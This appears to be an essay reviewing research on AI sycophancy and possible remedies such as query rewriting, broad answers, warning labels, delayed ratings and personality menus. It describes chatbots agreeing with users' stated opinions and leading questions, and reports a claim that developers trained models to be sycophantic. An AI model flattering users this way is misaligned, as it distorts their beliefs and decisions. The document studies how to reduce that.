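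Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards leaned towards the phrase they had searched for, and the two groups differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. People who saw identical results under different search terms did not differ in their beliefs, so the search results caused the effect.

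A slanted search can also affect what people do. In a study of 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who looked up the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who looked up its risks.

ChatGPT had a similar effect. Among 774 people who read its answers to slanted queries, beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which way the query leaned. The model, GPT-3.5, is now very old, but its answers did acknowledge the other side, so a short caveat is evidently not enough to balance an answer. Its answer on the benefits of caffeine, for instance, warned that too much could cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat.

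#### Correcting the user or correcting the answer

Leung and Urminsky first tried to get people to correct for the slant themselves. In a small study of 130 people, a second search did not weaken the link between what people believed before and after searching.

In a larger study, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. The researchers asked them how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite search term. The two groups' beliefs were 1.67 points apart on a seven-point scale when this question came at the end, but only 0.87 points apart when it came before the search. Asking it first removed about half of the effect, but people seem unlikely to ask themselves this question unprompted.

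Changing the answers helped without any effort from users. When 770 people looked up how age affects thinking, those who saw results from both sides had more positive beliefs afterward than those who saw results for their own search terms (3.88 compared with 3.28). In another study, 793 people asked a chatbot about the same subject. The researchers told the chatbot either to give the most relevant and accurate answer or to cover several perspectives in the same space. The broader answers again led to more positive beliefs (3.98 compared with 3.40).

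These studies show that broader answers change people's minds, but not whether their beliefs become more accurate, because Leung and Urminsky did not check the beliefs against the facts. The researchers also point out that broader results can expose some people to more misinformation and don't help someone who only wants to know the Eiffel Tower's opening hours.

Participants found the broad results and answers about as useful and relevant as the narrow ones, which is encouraging for companies that want to offer them. In another study, 84% of 101 people said they were interested in a "Search Broadly" button. But participants didn't have to choose between a broad chatbot and a narrow one, and a topic like caffeine matters less to people than who was right in an argument with their partner.

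Microsoft had already built something similar into its AI-assisted Bing search, which turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". But it did this inconsistently, and slanted searches about caffeine still shifted people's beliefs.

#### Questions instead of statements

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether rewriting a user's message makes assistants less sycophantic. They wrote 40 questions on debatable subjects, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They turned each question into statements of varying certainty and gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy. Sycophancy scores for the statements were 24 percentage points higher, and rose as the user sounded more certain.

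The researchers then tried several ways of handling the statements. The table shows estimated sycophancy on the study's statistical scale, where lower is better.

| How the model handled the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Answered it as written | 1.13 |
| Answered with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Rewrote it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| Answered a question that another model had written from it | −0.55 |

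The best method gave the answering model only the question. This makes the advice more independent, like asking a friend to guess the price of a repair without mentioning one's own guess.

Part of the improvement is almost automatic, though, because two AI models graded the replies for faults such as excessive agreement, and a plain question contains no opinion to agree with. Dubois and colleagues tested only models, so their results don't show whether people would make better decisions with the rewritten questions.

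A question can still reveal what the user wants. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 decisions between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. The models could answer only yes or no, and Parikh asked about each option in a separate prompt so that a model's own preference would cancel out.

On average, models answered yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. When the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna", that average rose by 24 percentage points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

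Asking for confirmation had a less predictable effect. Older models tended to agree more when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", but many newer ones agreed less. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 said yes 32 points less often when the user wrote "right?" and 14 points more often when the user wrote "maybe?" instead. Almost every model agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?".

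Parikh argues that the newer models are reacting to particular wording and have not learned to discount leading questions in general. Sounding unsure therefore doesn't protect users from sycophancy, even though Dubois and colleagues found more of it when users sounded certain. The studies measured different things, and models may say yes to "maybe?" partly because either option might be the better one.

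Even a neutral question can produce a misleading yes. Models answered yes to questions like "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time, averaged over the two options in each choice. If they answer yes to each option that often, they must answer yes to both at least 42% of the time. Someone who asks about only one option could mistake that yes for a recommendation.

Emotional messages can have a similar effect to stated opinions. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models the same situations with different cues from the user. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models more sycophantic, while requests for an independent judgement tended to make them less so.

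People who are upset are unlikely to edit their messages before sending them, so an interface that edited for them would probably help more than a guide to writing prompts. But it should still pass signs of distress to the part of the system that sets the tone, or the assistant may answer coldly when the user needs kindness.

Rewriting improves the advice without changing which assistant people choose. A company could do it in the background, and users who only wanted information might never notice. Users who wanted a reaction to their opinion would probably notice if the assistant ignored it.

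### Reading the advice

People can also protect their judgement by not forming their own opinion before considering advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, had students estimate the calories in various foods using other people's estimates. Some students knew which food they were judging. Others saw only a letter such as "K" instead of its name, so they had to rely entirely on the advice.

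The table shows the students' average error in calories, with their confidence in brackets. In the third study, students in the advice-only group then learned the food's name and could revise their estimate.

| Study | Knew the food | Advice only | After learning the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (67 students) | 76.2 (56%) | 66.0 (47%) | – |
| 2 (89 students) | 76.0 (56%) | 66.1 (48%) | – |
| 3 (92 students) | 78.2 (58%) | 63.9 (44%) | 66.2 (60%) |

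The students who knew less were more accurate in all three studies. In the first, those who knew the food's name gave an estimate before seeing any advice, and kept it unchanged 52.5% of the time. In the second, they gave no estimate beforehand but still did worse, so knowing the name was apparently enough for them to form an opinion and favour advice that fitted it.

The third study is the most useful in practice, because people can rarely avoid knowing what they are deciding about. Students who worked through the advice before learning the food's name kept most of the benefit once they knew it. They revised about 80% of their estimates, but their accuracy barely changed. Their confidence rose from 44% to 60%, so they seem to have thought their own knowledge had helped a good deal.

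An extra opinion is less valuable to people who have already seen five or six, as these students had. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel calculated the average error for different numbers of randomly chosen estimates. A single estimate was off by 91.2 calories on average, and the mean of two was off by 74.1. Going from five estimates to six reduced the error only from 58.8 to 55.2.

Someone can therefore leave out their own opinion when they ask five people, but not when they ask one assistant. With an assistant, they would do better to write down their own estimate, ask without mentioning it, and then average the two unless they have reason to think one is better. The experiments used numerical estimates and advisors of similar ability, and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel note that an expert consulting novices has good reason to trust their own view more.

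An interface could show a range of opinions before asking for the user's own. A company might hesitate to keep such a feature, because the people who used advice best felt least sure of the result. Users may take this uncertainty as a sign that the assistant is worse.

#### Counterarguments and second opinions

Assistants could also include the case against the user's plan in every answer. Even the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which was mostly supportive, reduced people's errors, and people found Leung and Urminsky's broad chatbot no less useful. But people approved less of Naveed and Fain's accuracy-focused assistant, so it may matter whether the assistant sets out both sides or tells users directly that they are wrong.

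Companies have reason to be careful about making assistants candid by default. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that, according to former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin, developers deliberately trained for sycophancy after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. People can accept an argument against a plan more easily than criticism of their character, but his account shows how quickly a company may retreat from candour.

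Users can also ask several assistants. This helps only as far as the assistants make different mistakes. If n advisors are equally accurate, their errors average zero and each pair of errors has correlation r, averaging their answers multiplies the error variance by

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors of ten equally accurate assistants have a correlation of 0.6, averaging their answers reduces the error variance to 64% of a single assistant's. Averaging the answers of two such advisors whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces it to 60%. A user who consults one assistant and one well-informed friend may therefore learn more than a user who consults ten assistants trained on similar text.

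*The Illusion of Consensus* found that people are poor at discounting agreement that comes from a shared source. An interface could show when several answers rely on the same report, but that might not be enough, since people can overlook a shared source even when they know that independence matters. Asking every assistant the same slanted question makes the problem worse, because the slant alone may lead them all to agree.

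Comparing assistants' answers can also change which assistant people use, because it shows them that another one would have objected. Few companies will want to display a competitor's answer beside their own, so these comparisons are more likely to come from an independent service or from users themselves.

### Labels and a neutral tone

The evidence that warning people works is poor, though warnings seem like the simplest solution. Cheng and colleagues showed each of 801 people an AI-written reply to an imagined dispute and said that it came from either a person or an AI system. People who thought the reply came from AI trusted it less, rated it lower and were less willing to return for more advice. But the label did not detectably reduce the effect of affirmation on whether they felt in the right or wanted to make amends.

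In a separate experiment with 804 people, a neutral, machine-like tone did not protect people either. The label in the first experiment was mild, since anyone who opens a chatbot already knows it is AI. A more specific warning might have worked better.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels: a basic warning, one about sycophancy, and one about the impact of sycophancy. The labels changed what people thought of the AI but did not reduce its influence on them. The researchers had predicted this result, and they counted a label as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more.

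This seems to contradict Chandra and colleagues' simulations, in which users who knew about sycophancy were much safer. But the simulated users knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its evidence, so they could work out how much to discount each reply. People who read a label learn that an assistant may flatter them, but not which parts of an answer to doubt or what the assistant left out.

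Labels lower trust, so they might still affect which assistant people choose. For the same reason, a company is unlikely to put a strong label on its own product unless a regulator requires all its competitors to do the same.

### After the decision

In the choice experiments, feedback did more than anything else to turn people away from an agreeable but inaccurate advisor. An assistant could provide feedback by recording its advice and later asking the user what happened. For this to work, the advice has to include predictions that someone can check. "There's a 70% chance you'll have an offer by June" is easier to score than "this could be a great move for you".

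One person's record of an assistant's advice would be only a rough guide to how good the assistant is. Suppose one assistant is right 80% of the time and another 60%. Over ten decisions each, the worse one will do at least as well as the better one about 22% of the time. Combining many users' records would solve this problem, but people would still see only the result of the option they chose. Users who reply months later may also differ from those who don't.

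Developers would get better training data if they asked users to rate advice only after its outcome is known. The Decoder reports that Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and documented cases that undermined users' ability to make decisions. Users at first rated some of these conversations positively, so training on immediate ratings would encourage more like them.

Delayed ratings also exposed the less honest assistant in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. But they take longer to collect and there are fewer of them, and a company that reminds users of its assistant's mistakes may look worse than a competitor that doesn't. Business customers have the best chance of getting this feature, because they can keep their own records and compare suppliers.

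### What users do for themselves

Many users have found their own ways to counter sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. By a rough keyword count, about 8% of the discussions mentioned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy.

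Some users asked open questions that didn't hint at the answer they wanted. One gave the example of asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of whether a banana had made them ill. Others asked what they were overlooking, told the assistant to challenge faulty reasoning, or pretended to be someone else. Some compared answers from several assistants, and one switched to Grok after it called an offensive joke rude.

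The study recorded what people tried but did not measure whether it worked. Dubois and colleagues' results support asking neutral questions more than they support writing in the third person. When a model rephrased "I believe" as "the user believes" before answering, sycophancy fell only slightly, and by less than when the model was simply told not to be sycophantic.

Bhalla and Gligorić found that instructions can fail too, but the instruction they tested also required a one-word answer, which left the model little room to reconsider.

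Some users skipped the compliments. That saves time, but it probably does little to improve their judgement, because one-sided arguments influence people more than praise does. All these methods also depend on users noticing the problem, and the users most at risk are those who think the assistant is being objective.

Other users on the forum wanted affirmation. Roughly 10% of discussions included positive comments about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and roughly 9% included expressions of serious concern. Some people said the assistant's support had helped them through trauma or isolation. These reports don't show that the agreement itself helped, but they explain why a company would be reluctant to remove it for everyone.

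#### Personality menus

ChatGPT already lets people choose a preset personality or write their own instructions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes a wider shift in the industry towards personalisation and user choice. Companies can easily keep offering such choices because they can satisfy people who want candour without losing those who want warmth.

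Whether a menu of personalities restores the pressure towards agreement depends on what the company would otherwise offer. Just over half of the people who compared assistants in that paper chose the sycophantic one. If the company would otherwise give that assistant to everyone, a menu lets the rest avoid it. But if the alternative is a single, fairly candid assistant, a menu lets more than half of users switch to one that flatters them. Developers who then train each personality on its own users' ratings could make the agreeable one even more agreeable.

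A menu could instead separate tone from judgement, so that users could choose a warm or blunt style but get the same assessment of their plans. This seems worth trying, since tone made no detectable difference to the harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. But the menu would remove the option that some people want most, and a competitor could still offer that option.

When people choose an assistant's personality may also matter. Someone who sets up an assistant before they need advice may choose a candid one, because people expect to value expertise. If they can change the setting during an argument with the assistant, they may switch to a friendlier personality just when the criticism becomes useful. A company could test this by briefly delaying personality changes for some users, chosen at random, and checking which personality they still want the next day.
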